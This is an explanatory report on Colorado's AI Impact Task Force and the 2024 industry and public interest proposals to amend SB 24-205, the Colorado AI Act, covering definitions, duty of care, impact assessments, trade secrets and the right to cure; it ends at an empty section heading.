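# Brittany Morris Saunders and Colorado's AI Impact Task Force, 2024 to 2025

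## The law, the task force and Saunders' seat on it

Brittany Morris Saunders is president and chief executive of the Colorado Technology Association (CTA), a trade group for technology companies in the state. In 2024 Governor Jared Polis appointed her to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, a 26-member body that the legislature created to study how Colorado should regulate artificial intelligence. The task force met from August 2024 to January 2025, and much of its work became an argument over SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which Polis had signed in May 2024. In December 2024 CTA and two allied business groups, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, gave the task force a joint industry draft of proposed amendments to the act.

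CTA had more than 300 member companies when The Colorado Sun (2024) reported on the signing of the act. The Consumer Technology Association, a separate national body with the same initials, also lobbied on the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) lists it among the groups that urged Polis to reject the bill, but it was not one of the three groups behind the joint industry draft. Saunders' public role in the dispute comes from her position at the Colorado association. Rocky Mountain Voice, for instance, quotes her on the law as the association's president and CEO.

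### What SB 24-205 required

The act dealt with high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Legislators were concerned about algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability, that results from using an AI system. The discrimination did not have to be intentional, so an employer could break the law with résumé-screening software that nobody had designed to disfavor anyone.

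The act imposed duties on businesses that build or substantially modify AI systems, called developers, and on businesses that use high-risk systems, called deployers. If a software firm sells a screening tool to a hospital chain that hires with it, the software firm is the developer and the hospital chain is the deployer. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to the official summary of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that a business had used reasonable care if it completed certain listed tasks, and the state would have to rebut that presumption.

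The law mainly required a developer to disclose information. It had to give deployers a statement about the system and the documents they would need to assess its effects, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

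Deployers had more duties than developers. They had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment (a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards) and check each system for discrimination every year. They had to notify a consumer when a high-risk system would make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in it. The consumer could correct wrong personal data and appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers also had to publish a statement about the systems they used and report any algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of finding it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties.

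The law also required any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not it was high-risk, to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI. Banks and insurers already under comparable rules counted as compliant. A business could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognized risk management framework and had taken specified steps to find and correct its own violations.

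Only the attorney general, who could also write rules to implement it, could enforce SB 24-205. A violation was a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, but consumers who suspected discrimination could not sue under the act. Its duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but never took effect because the legislature postponed them and then replaced the act in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

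### Why revision began at once

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and the House passed it 41 to 22 on May 8, the last day of the session. Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on matching bills that other states might copy. Then Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, and the Connecticut bill died a day before Colorado's passed. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Rodriguez kept pursuing the bill despite calls, some from Polis's administration, to make it create a task force instead.

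Jon Nordmark of Iterate AI and Patrick Geselbracht of Slalom, both CTA member companies, testified for CTA before a House committee on May 4. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists both witnesses as testifying to amend the bill, while the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state labor federation, opposed it outright. Saunders is not among the witnesses.

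CTA was blunter once the bill had passed. On May 16, the day before the signing, it sent Polis a letter that it shared with The Colorado Sun. The letter called the lawmaking "rushed" and complained that industry had had little chance to test the text. CTA objected mainly to the definition of AI, which it said was broad enough to describe all software, and to the right of appeal. It argued that consumers would not know whether discrimination had caused a decision, so they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse", and that this would burden companies and discourage developers from doing business in Colorado.

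CTA was right about the scope of the right to appeal, which covered any adverse consequential decision arising from a high-risk system, whether or not anyone suspected bias. Its complaint that the act defined AI too broadly is weaker than it sounds, because the expensive duties applied only to high-risk systems. The letter is CTA's, and the Colorado Sun's article does not mention Saunders or show whether she wrote or signed it.

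When Polis signed the bill on May 17, he sent legislators a letter explaining why he had done so "with reservations". Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes him as objecting to a "complex compliance regime" for every developer and deployer doing business in the state, with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He feared a patchwork of state laws, wanted Congress to act, and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect. He signed partly because the act would not take effect until 2026, which left time for changes.

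A week later, in *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), TechNet and fifteen other organizations thanked him for those reservations and asked for a place on an interim task force where they could press their case. Neither CTA nor the Colorado Chamber is among the printed signatories.

Consumer advocates also had complaints. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small business exemption far too broad. He still thought the bill was about as good as he could have hoped for. He defended the act but wanted to amend it, and he would soon serve on the task force with Saunders.

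On June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published a joint letter that made the promise of revision more specific. They promised to narrow the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones and to focus regulation on developers rather than on smaller companies that only use AI inside software bought from others. They wanted to replace proactive disclosure with ordinary enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact. A consumer's "appeal" would become a complaint to the attorney general. They also said they were open to delaying the act.

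Weiser's and Rodriguez's signatures on the letter matter more than Polis's because Polis had doubted the act from the start. Rodriguez had sponsored it, and Weiser's office had told legislators that it feared the bill had too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance. A month after passage, the letter gave industry a list of concessions that the act's own sponsor had endorsed in principle, though it did not commit anyone to particular wording.

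### HB 24-1468 and its 26 seats

The three officials expected their talks to run alongside the work of a task force that the legislature had already provided for. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) turned an older task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and gave it a much wider brief. The new task force had ten issues to study, including the definition of key terms, the notices that companies should give consumers, numerical benchmarks for measuring algorithmic discrimination, ways for auditors to verify companies' claims, and biometric technology. None of the ten mentions SB 24-205. The task force had to meet at least five times, post summaries of its meetings, and report to the legislature's Joint Technology Committee and the governor's office by February 1, 2025.

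Five officials appointed 24 of the 26 members. The president of the Senate and the speaker of the House appointed seven each, the governor six, and the two minority leaders two each. The attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees, held the other two seats.

Saunders was one of the governor's six appointees. HB 24-1468 reserved her seat for a representative of an organization "that represents small business deployers and small business developers"; the notice in Kiowa County Press, *Latest Colorado Boards and Commissions Appointments announced*, has "or" instead of "and". Either way, she was there to speak for small companies that build AI systems and those that use them. The statute gave separate seats to a developer, a deployer and a general industry association.

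Both of CTA's partners in the joint industry draft also had people on the task force. Polis appointed Loren Furman, president and chief executive of the Colorado Chamber, to a seat for a statewide business organization. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber President and CEO Loren Furman Appointed to Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force* credits her with a critical role in negotiating SB 24-205. Ruthie Barko came from TechNet, a national group with over 90 technology companies as members, according to its *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024). Nordmark, who had testified for CTA in May, took the developer's seat. Other members with industry or technical backgrounds included Luke Swanson of Ibotta in the seat for financial technology, David MacLeod for security technology and Seth Sternberg for health care.

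Scherer was the best-known critic of industry's position among the members. The speaker's letter of appointment (McCluskie, 2024) names him, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, and Henry Claypool, who held the seat for an organization representing people with disabilities. Other members included Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, and Vivek Krishnamurthy, whom Polis chose to represent people who have historically experienced algorithmic discrimination.

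Rodriguez chaired the task force, with Representative Brianna Titone, who had carried SB 24-205 in the House, as vice chair. The act's sponsors would therefore lead the discussion of its problems. The members split into a technology industry coalition and a public interest coalition, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*.

### From August to December 2024

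The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force held six meetings, according to its *Report and Recommendations* (2025). The first, on August 29, covered procedure. On September 16, task force member Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, spoke about definitions of AI, and another member, Tatiana Rice, spoke about SB 24-205 and other states' laws. Members also heard that day from a speaker for BSA, a software trade group.

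Substantial advocacy began on October 21. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Agenda* (2024) for that day lists ten speakers from business, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several Colorado start-ups, and four with a public interest perspective. Business speakers were scheduled for 130 minutes and public interest speakers for 75. Six of the fourteen speakers were task force members, including Barko, Nordmark, Scherer and Gedye. Saunders was not listed. The November 13 meeting was devoted to state agencies, including the attorney general's office.

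By the December 20 meeting, each coalition had put its demands into writing. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Agenda* (2024) gives an hour to CTA, the Colorado Chamber and TechNet, an hour to public interest and consumer groups, and then ninety minutes to discussion among the members. The sixth meeting, on January 31, 2025, dealt with the recommendations.

The December agenda names no individual speaker for the business groups, but their slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), show that Mark Champoux presented "for" CTA "and its partners" TechNet and the Colorado Chamber. Champoux was a partner at the Denver law firm Davis Graham and a former senior official at the US Department of Justice. The Colorado Technology Association's *AI Tech Affairs Briefing* (2025) calls him CTA's adviser on AI legislation and regulation, and Davis Graham & Stubbs' *Mark Champoux*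 lists him as a member of CTA's policy council in 2020. CTA thus supplied the spokesman, and its name came first on the title slide, but the proposals belonged to all three groups. How they divided the drafting is not on record.

The task force's final report mentions Saunders only in its list of members, and the agendas for September, October and December do not name her as a presenter. This is weak evidence that she stayed silent, since agendas leave out what members say from their seats, and she may well have spoken in the discussion after Champoux's presentation. But without a record of her remarks, the arguments on his slides can safely be attributed to the coalition but not to her.

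Champoux put the June letter from Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez on his first slide after the title, before any proposals. This made tactical sense because several of the coalition's main requests, such as turning the consumer's appeal into a report to the attorney general, followed what the three officials had already said they would do. The coalition's text was still unfinished, and the legislature's website lists it among the December materials as "Tech Associations Consolidated Draft Proposals". Champoux marked three subjects as still under review: the substantial factor test, the information that developers must give deployers about uses outside their contracts, and the exceptions for small business, which was the subject most closely related to Saunders' seat.

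## Which systems and decisions the law should cover

What SB 24-205 covers depends on how it defines "algorithmic discrimination", "consequential decision", "high-risk AI system" and "substantial factor". Narrowing any of these definitions could exempt a product from the law without changing the duties it imposes. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce sought changes to all four, though they had no new wording ready for "substantial factor".

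The public interest groups wanted legislators to keep or widen the law's scope. In an open letter posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), thirteen of them urged policymakers to keep the "broad definition of covered systems" because it made the law harder to evade. EPIC's *Advocacy Groups Call on Colorado Lawmakers to Strengthen the State's AI Act* (2024) dates the letter to December 10, ten days before the business groups presented their draft.

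### Algorithmic discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on any of twelve listed characteristics, including race, sex, disability and limited proficiency in English, or on any other characteristic that state or federal law protects.

The business groups wanted to replace the quoted phrase with "a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws" and add citizenship status to the list. They argued that their version would match existing law and avoid a "potentially vague" phrase. According to Byte Back (2024), CTA's panelist told the task force on December 20 that borrowing existing legal definitions would prevent conflicting interpretations.

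The amendment's effect would have depended on the meaning of "unlawful", which the act does not define. If it means unlawful under some other statute, the amendment would mostly have clarified the wording. But an attorney general could have argued for a broader reading, which the draft would have ruled out. The state would have had to name an existing law and show that the use of the system violated it, subject to any defenses that law allows. Businesses' lawyers would already have known that standard, but consumers would have lost any protection the act offered beyond existing law.

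The public interest groups offered no alternative definition in their slides. They focused more on what the law required of companies, and wanted an outright ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. They also wanted the act to build on existing civil rights law, so other points were harder to settle than the definition. A later bill to amend the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, took the business groups' approach and tied the term to violations of other applicable law.

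### Consequential decisions

Under the enacted act, a decision is consequential if it has a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer gets something in any of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The draft proposed new wording for four of these areas and left financial services, essential government services, health care and insurance unchanged.

| Area | Enacted act | Joint industry draft |
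|---|---|---|
| Education | "education enrollment or an education opportunity" | "access or admission to, or enrollment at, an educational institution" |
| Employment | "employment or an employment opportunity" | The same, but only for significant effects on hiring, promotion, termination or pay |
| Housing | "housing" | "the purchase or renting of a primary residence" |
| Legal services | "a legal service" | Apparently removed, since insurance becomes the last item |

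The business groups called the old terms vague and overly broad. According to Byte Back, CTA's panelist said companies had trouble working out whether the law applied to them. That is a fair complaint about "an employment opportunity", which could mean a job or a place on a training course.

The new wording also removed coverage that might matter a great deal to workers and tenants. In employment, it was limited to hiring, promotion, termination and pay, so it might not cover software that assigns tasks or sets the pace of work in a warehouse. The public interest groups had such software in mind when they listed "algorithmic management systems" that threaten workers' health and safety among the harms companies should assess. In education, the draft kept admissions but dropped the phrase most likely to cover a scholarship. In housing, it left out second homes and arguably evictions, because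 evicting a tenant is not obviously a decision about "renting".

### High-risk systems and the exclusions

The draft kept the act's basic test for a high-risk system and changed the list of what falls outside it.

The enacted act's definition of a high-risk system excludes any system intended to perform "a narrow procedural task". It also excludes systems that detect patterns in past decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. It excludes 18 listed technologies, among them calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and some chatbots, only if they do not make a consequential decision or become a substantial factor in one. A spreadsheet that scores loan applicants with AI could therefore still be high-risk.

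The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank represented on the task force by Tatiana Rice, said critics might find the list redundant, but thought the sponsor had probably included it for clarity and to win support. *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (dated 2025, evidently a slip for 2024), a letter from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that the many exceptions show how hard it is to define AI without regulating all consumer software. The group wanted sector-specific rules instead, and warned that the act gave people less protection from discrimination offline than online.

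The draft added outright exclusions for systems that improve the result of a completed human activity and for systems that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment that is relevant to a consequential decision". It also added data security systems, tools for optimizing systems or infrastructure, and "other internal business operations tools" to the list of technologies. CTA's panelist said the aim was to separate AI that makes important decisions about people's lives from AI that makes a business more efficient.

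The term "internal business operations tools" could describe most human resources software, but the draft appears to exclude these tools only under the same condition as calculators and spreadsheets, so a tool that substantially affected who got a job would still be high-risk. The exclusion for preparatory tasks has no such condition. A system could strongly influence a decision and still fall outside the law if its intended role was preparatory.

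The public interest groups said they could accept exemptions for things that truly fell outside the law's purpose. In *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the Public interest coalition's slides for the December 20 meeting, they complained that many of the act's exemptions seemed to come from the EU's AI Act and Connecticut's SB 2, which cover far more uses of AI. They argued that some exemptions had little to do with decision-making and that others were worryingly vague. They singled out a clause that lifts any obligation that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of a person", including free speech. In a July 2025 appeal to legislators, Consumer Reports (2025) and its allies called the undefined exclusion for narrow procedural tasks a loophole.

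In May CTA had objected chiefly to the definition of AI, but the joint industry draft left that definition unchanged. It instead narrowed the definition of a developer to businesses that build or substantially modify *high-risk* systems for use in Colorado. This would have answered much of CTA's concern, but it would also have created a gap that the business groups did not mention in their notes. The act's rule that consumers must know when they are dealing with AI applied only to developers and deployers. A company that built only an ordinary customer service chatbot would have been neither under the new definition, so the rule would not have applied to it.

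### Substantial factor

The enacted test is easy to meet. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making a consequential decision and "is capable of altering the outcome", even if other factors weigh more. The term also includes any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision.

The business groups wanted a clearer test but had not settled on one. Their draft repeats the enacted wording beside the note "Proposal pending further review". The public interest groups still argued against the likely alternatives, saying that "controlling factor", or any narrower version of "substantial factor", would "eviscerate" the law.

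They point out that people often do not know when a company has used an automated system to judge them. Companies have reasons not to tell them, since automated decisions are unpopular, disclosure attracts regulators, and the tool may not work well. Under a narrow test, the company decides whether the software mattered enough to trigger the law. If it decides the software did not, it sends no notice, and nobody outside the company learns there was an automated judgment to challenge.

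The groups offered New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring as a warning. It covers only systems that effectively replace or dominate human decision-making, so an employer can say that a person has the final word even if managers just follow the software's recommendation. The groups cited a study that found companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance. They also blamed weak enforcement, so it is unclear from New York's experience how much damage the definition did by itself. The argument about secrecy is stronger and does not rely on New York. If a legal test depends on how much weight an employer gave to a score, the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

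Most of the groups would have preferred a broader test than Colorado's. They pointed to a California law, AB 2885, which defines an automated decision system as one that helps or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. They also quoted a Texas bill by Representative Giovanni Capriglione that used the term "contributing factor" for anything intended for consideration "solely or with other criteria", whether or not it could change the result. The groups warned that they would raise these proposals if legislators reopened the definition of AI or of covered decisions.

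On January 31, members briefly debated what should count as consequential decisions and substantial factors, Byte Back reported. Some wanted to broaden the definitions and others wanted to narrow them. The law that replaced SB 24-205 in 2026 uses a different phrase. Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes it as covering technology that processes personal data and that businesses use to "materially influence" consequential decisions.

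### A hiring tool under both texts

A hypothetical example, not taken from either side, shows the difference. A Denver company advertises a job and receives 400 applications from Colorado residents. Software scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications and invites five people to interview.

The enacted act covers this software because turning someone down for a job is a consequential decision, the ranking helps the recruiter make it, and a different ranking could change the result. "Narrow procedural task" is a poor description of judging which of 400 people best suits a job, though the software's maker might describe ranking that way.

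Most of the draft's changes make no difference here. Hiring is still on the list of employment decisions, and the wording of the substantial factor test is unchanged. But the maker could now argue that the software performs a preparatory task, because it only puts the applications in order for the recruiter to assess.

The maker's argument is plausible for the 20 people whose applications the recruiter reads. It is much weaker for the other 380, because the ranking is the only assessment they get, and a court might well reject the argument for that reason. Still, the maker would have a respectable case, which it does not have under the enacted text, and it could act on its own reading unless the attorney general challenged it. The applicants might never find out, which is the problem the public interest groups had described.

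The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for preparatory tasks, but it doesn't apply when a system profiles individuals, as applicant-ranking software normally does. The joint industry draft has no such limit. Adding the condition that already applies to spreadsheets and calculators would have solved most of the problem.

### Creditors and other exempt businesses

The draft would also have exempted whole businesses from the act, including entities supervised by the Federal Housing Finance Agency and any creditor subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. In their note on this clause, the business groups wrote only that it provides clarity. They gave a fuller reason in their note on a related proposal to extend the existing bank exemption to banks' service providers. There they argued that financial models already face federal oversight and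 anti-bias testing, and that their makers train them on carefully controlled data.

The argument against regulating the same lending model twice is reasonable, but the enacted act had already dealt with much of that problem. It treated a bank or credit union as compliant if regulators examined it under rules that were at least as strict as Colorado's and required it to audit its AI regularly for discrimination and reduce any it found. The proposed exemption for creditors set no such conditions.

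The exemption also covered the creditor as a whole, not just its credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act defines creditors broadly enough to include many businesses that are not banks, such as retailers that regularly extend credit to customers. Read literally, the draft would have exempted a furniture chain with its own payment plan from the whole Colorado act, even when it used AI to choose employees. The federal law does not regulate hiring, so the argument about double regulation cannot justify exempting the chain's hiring decisions.

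### The small business exemption

The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees from having a risk management program, completing impact assessments and annual reviews, and publishing a statement about their systems. These deployers still had to meet their other duties, including those owed directly to consumers.

This exemption applied only if the deployer did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied. A firm of 30 people could use off-the-shelf ranking software without assessing it, but would lose the exemption if it trained the software on records of its own past hires. Developers had no exemption based on size, so a start-up with six employees that built such software had the same duties as a large developer.

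The gap mattered directly to Saunders, whose seat represented small developers as well as small deployers. Yet the joint industry draft proposed no change to the exemption, which the three groups were still reviewing. The narrower definitions would have benefited the largest companies as well as small ones.

The public interest groups thought the exemption was already too generous. They said its 50-employee threshold was far higher than those in other civil rights, labor and consumer protection laws, and that no company should qualify if it used AI to make decisions about large numbers of people. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges* (2025), written for employers, reports an opposing argument for extending relief to mid-sized businesses that may lack the resources for full impact assessments.

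The dispute became heated on January 31. Some members wanted to extend the exemption to developers, and others warned that this could weaken accountability. One member suggested exempting nobody and varying the requirements by company size. Representative Titone argued for judging companies by their impact instead of their size. Her example was Pied Piper, the fictional start-up in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, with its small staff and millions of users. Byte Back does not name the other speakers, so it is unclear from its account which position, if any, Saunders took.

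Titone's argument is strongest for developers. Headcount is a poor measure of the six-person start-up's impact, because its software might rank applicants for hundreds of employers. It works better for an employer of 30 people that hires a few workers a year and so judges few applicants. But headcount is easier to check than the number of people affected, and a start-up may not know how many decisions its customers make with its product. A threshold based on the number of people affected would therefore need its own reporting rules, which would add to the paperwork small companies wanted to avoid.

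## Duty of care, impact assessments and liability

In the business groups' presentation, Champoux listed the right to cure, the consumer appeal and disclosure to the attorney general under "Key Proposals", and ended with a slide called "Clarifications to Duty of Care". Although it came last, the duty of care proposal was the groups' most important change to companies' duties. The wording in the joint industry draft would have changed what the state had to prove whenever it accused a company of taking too little care.

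### Reasonable care

As enacted, SB 24-205 required companies to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Courts use the same standard in negligence cases, where a judge or jury asks what a sensible business would have done in the same position. A company whose software discriminates has therefore not necessarily broken the duty. A risk is known if the company is actually aware of it, and reasonably foreseeable if a careful company would have anticipated it, even if this one did not.

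The draft would have deleted "reasonably foreseeable" for developers. If a developer trained hiring software on the records of a firm that mostly hired men, a careful engineer would expect the software to favor men. Under the enacted act, the attorney general could argue this without showing that anyone at the developer had thought of it. Under the draft, the state would have had to prove that the developer knew. The evidence would usually be in the developer's emails and test results, and the developer would be less likely to know if it had tested less.

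The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce justified the deletion by saying that the law expected developers to "anticipate or predict uses" of their systems. This was true of the law's documentation rules, which refer to "reasonably foreseeable uses", but not of the enacted duty of care, which covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses". For example, a developer that sold software for ranking job applicants owed no such duty to tenants if a landlord misused it to choose among them. Deleting "reasonably foreseeable uses" from the documentation rules would have met the complaint without changing the duty of care.

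It is less certain how far the draft changed deployers' duty. The business groups wrote that they were revising that clause "to conform" with the one for developers, which suggests they meant to drop "reasonably foreseeable" there too. But their instruction to remove the phrase throughout applies only to the developers' section. If they changed only the developers' clause, deployers would have been responsible for foreseeable risks that developers could ignore. In August 2025, legislators again fought over how to divide liability between developers and deployers.

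The draft clearly changed the presumption for both. Suppose a hospital chain has completed every task on the act's list, but its recruiters have complained for months that the screening tool rejects almost everyone over 50. Under the enacted act, the completed tasks create a presumption of reasonable care that the attorney general can rebut with those complaints. The draft "deemed" the chain to have used reasonable care once it complied, so the complaints would no longer matter to that question. The attorney general would have to show that the chain had done one of the tasks badly.

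The change would have given companies useful certainty. Under a duty of care, a business that has done everything the statute lists cannot easily tell what else a court might expect of it. But the change would also have replaced a duty to protect people with a duty to complete a list. Protection would then have depended on what the list included, and other parts of the draft would have shortened it.

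The public interest coalition objected to relying on a duty of care at all. Its members argued that American law generally prohibits discrimination whether or not the company took care to prevent it, and that a single biased system could violate the rights of millions. They said the Supreme Court had ruled 50 years earlier that discrimination does not require intent. This is true of federal employment law but not of every anti-discrimination law. They filed their own marked-up version of the act for the December meeting, and the Colorado General Assembly lists it among the meeting's materials. The open letter posted by the Consumer Federation of America also called the act's presumptions and defenses "unnecessary and overbroad".

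SB 24-205 left every existing discrimination claim in place, and its presumption applied only when the attorney general sued under the act, which partly answers their fear that AI would get a laxer standard. A rejected applicant could still bring an ordinary employment discrimination case, but she would often have no sign that software had been used to evaluate her. The act's notices and records were supposed to provide that information.

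### Impact assessments and risk programs

As enacted, the act required a deployer to assess each high-risk system at least once a year, and again within 90 days after any "intentional and substantial modification" became available. Each assessment had to describe, among other things, how the deployer measured the system's performance and monitored it after launch.

Under the draft, no deployer would have to complete an impact assessment more than once a year. If a company finished its assessment in January and its supplier replaced the ranking model in March, the enacted act would require a new assessment by June. The draft would let the company use the new model to rank applicants until the following January without assessing it.

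The business groups also objected to regular assessments of systems that had not materially changed, so they may have meant to drop the fixed yearly assessment as well. Whether a system needed another assessment would then depend on what counted as a modification. The enacted act counted any deliberate change that created a new reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, while the draft counted only a change that materially increased a *known* risk. A company that knew of no new risk could therefore go for years without a second assessment, even though an assessment would be the most likely way to find one.

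Their complaint about cost is still fair. Suppliers update software often, and a deployer with a dozen systems might face several assessments a year for each. The act gave some relief by letting deployers use one assessment for a set of comparable systems and reuse a similar assessment done for another law. The draft would have let companies reuse the rest of their documentation in the same way.

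The business groups also objected to the act's record-keeping rule, which required deployers to keep all their assessments for at least three years after a system's "final deployment". They pointed out that companies continually upgrade their systems, so it is hard to say when a final deployment occurs. They proposed keeping each assessment for three years after its completion. If a system were in use for ten years, a company could then discard the first assessment in year three instead of year thirteen. Discarding it early would save little money, since the files are small, and could destroy the best evidence of when the company first learned of a problem.

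The groups also wanted the law to give companies credit for following outside standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. The act as enacted required a deployer's risk management program to be reasonable given such standards, the company's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. The draft presumed that a system met the law's related requirements if it conformed to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework, "or parts thereof".

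The new sentence would have spared a company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 building a second program for Colorado, but it left out the act's condition that any other framework be at least as strict as the law. The standards are also a poor fit because they mostly describe how an organization should work, and an organization can follow good procedures and still run a biased system.

The public interest groups wanted broader assessments. They asked companies to test whether a system was valid, meaning whether it measured what its maker claimed, and to look for violations of labor, privacy and consumer protection law. Deployers would also have to consider whether a tool created barriers for people who were disabled, pregnant or breastfeeding, and what accommodations might help. The request for validity testing is the strongest, because a hiring test that measures nothing useful can harm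 applicants of every race and sex equally, and an assessment confined to discrimination would miss that harm.

### Documentation and trade secrets

A deployer can assess a system properly only if the developer explains it. The act as enacted required developers to supply information on training data, known limitations, tests for discrimination, and how people should use and monitor the system. It also had two catch-all clauses, covering all other information the deployer needed to comply and anything reasonably necessary to understand and monitor the system's outputs. The business groups wanted to remove requirements they called "vague, arguably redundant", and the overlap between these clauses partly supports their complaint.

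They also wanted to delete a reference to dataset cards, short documents describing the data behind a system, because disclosing them might reveal trade secrets. The risk was small because the act already exempted trade secrets and mentioned the cards only as an example of how a developer might provide information "to the extent feasible".

The draft would have widened that exemption to "other confidential or proprietary information". The business groups said that sensitive information did not always meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that Connecticut's SB 2 had similar wording. According to Byte Back, industry advocates argued at the task force's last meeting that explaining how their systems worked could help competitors and foreign adversaries, and they cited the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

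The public interest groups said the original bill had contained the same broad words, which they had refused to accept. They argued that companies routinely describe ordinary business information as a trade secret, and that the word "confidential" would let companies withhold anything they chose to label that way. The enacted wording was a compromise that let companies withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and required deployers to tell consumers when they did so. The groups said that if legislators reopened the subject, they would try to remove the trade secret exemption.

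They had the stronger argument. The act exempted documents filed with the attorney general from the state's open records law, so competitors could not use that law to obtain them. The statements companies had to publish were summaries. Most of the detailed technical information went to developers' own customers, whom developers can ask to sign confidentiality agreements. The draft kept the duty to tell people about withheld information and extended it to developers, but someone told that the information is "proprietary" has little means of testing the claim.

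The draft put its general confidentiality clause in subsection 9 of the act's list of exemptions. As enacted, that subsection requires a company to prove that it qualifies for any exemption it claims. The business groups did not explain whether they meant to replace this rule or move it. Without that rule, the state might have had to prove that an exemption did not apply, often using documents that only the company held.

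### Penalties and the right to cure

The attorney general and district attorneys normally share public enforcement of Colorado's consumer protection law, and consumers can bring their own claims, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch's jury instructions. SB 24-205, however, gave enforcement power only to the attorney general.

The penalties could still be large. The consumer protection statute, as published by FindLaw, allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction separately. The maximum rises to $50,000 when the victim is elderly, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*, a summary of the bill that raised the amounts. If the Denver company forgot to tell any of its 400 applicants about its ranking software, it could theoretically face up to $8 million at the ordinary rate. A court could order far less, but a small employer would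 have reason to worry.

The business groups proposed a right to cure. Before suing, the attorney general would have to send the company a notice describing the violation and the steps needed to fix it. If the company took those steps within 90 days, the state could not sue over that violation. The groups wanted the law to encourage compliance instead of "punishing good faith actors" who missed a technical requirement of a new regulatory system.

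They described the draft's cure period as restoring something from earlier versions of the bill, which is only partly right. The bill the Colorado General Assembly first considered gave companies 60 days to cure a violation, applied for only one year, and covered only violations that could be cured. The draft gave companies longer, had no end date, and did not require that the violation be curable. It also applied regardless of how many people were harmed and made no exception for repeat offenders.

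The enacted act already included a defense for companies that corrected their own violations, which partly overlapped with the proposed right to cure. To use the defense, a company had to prove that it had found the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, whereas the right to cure would also protect a company that did nothing until the attorney general wrote to it.

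A right to cure makes most sense for violations a company can fix, such as a missing web page or a late assessment. Discrimination is harder to undo, because the employer may have filled the job by the time a notice arrives, and correcting the software will not help the rejected applicant. According to Byte Back, CTA's panelist told the task force that a right to cure would not excuse discrimination because other laws already forbade it. That is true, but the victim would have to bring a case under one of those laws, probably with less information than the attorney general had.

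The public interest groups thought the existing defense was already too broad. They wanted to limit it to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that the company could not have discovered with reasonable diligence. The Denver company would not qualify, because its missing notices affected too many consumers. The groups also wanted district attorneys and consumers to be able to sue, arguing that privacy laws across the country were "woefully underenforced". Private suits would have made the act much harder to ignore, but also much riskier for small firms that made honest mistakes, so the dispute over the right to cure was partly about who else could sue.

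### Self-reporting and the attorney general's powers

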